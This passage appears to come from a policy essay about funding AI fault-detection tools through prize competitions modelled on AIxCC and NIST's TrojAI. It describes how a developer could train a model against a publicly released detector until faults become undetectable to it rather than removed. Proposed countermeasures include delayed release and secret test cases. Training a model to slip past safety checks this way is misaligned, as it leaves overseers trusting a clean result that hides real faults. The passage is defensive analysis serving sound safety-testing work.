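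This also fits the time companies allow. Developing a new tool takes far longer than the 30 days in the executive order, but running a finished one may fit within that limit, since the AIxCC final took about six days. Tools built over two years on open models could be ready whenever a new closed model arrived.

However, a company with the winning tool could train its model until the tool no longer flagged a fault, then advertise the clean result. The training might remove the fault, or it might only make the fault undetectable to that tool. Requiring open release worked well for software repair, but it could ruin a safety test because it makes this kind of training easy.

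A sponsor can partly prevent this by giving the winning tools to government testers first and releasing them after a year or so. It could also keep some of the tools' settings and test cases secret permanently, much as NIST held back a set of models in TrojAI. Neither measure works forever, so the sponsor would need to pay for new tools regularly. An agency used to paying for one spectacular final may find that recurring expense hard to justify.

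The sponsor would also want to know whether the tools find faults that nobody planted. Like DARPA after AIxCC, it could offer a second prize, this time for each fault that a tool finds in a released model. The developer should not decide which faults count, since it would be judging its own product. Outside judges would need to see the evidence, and for a closed model that would again require the company's consent.
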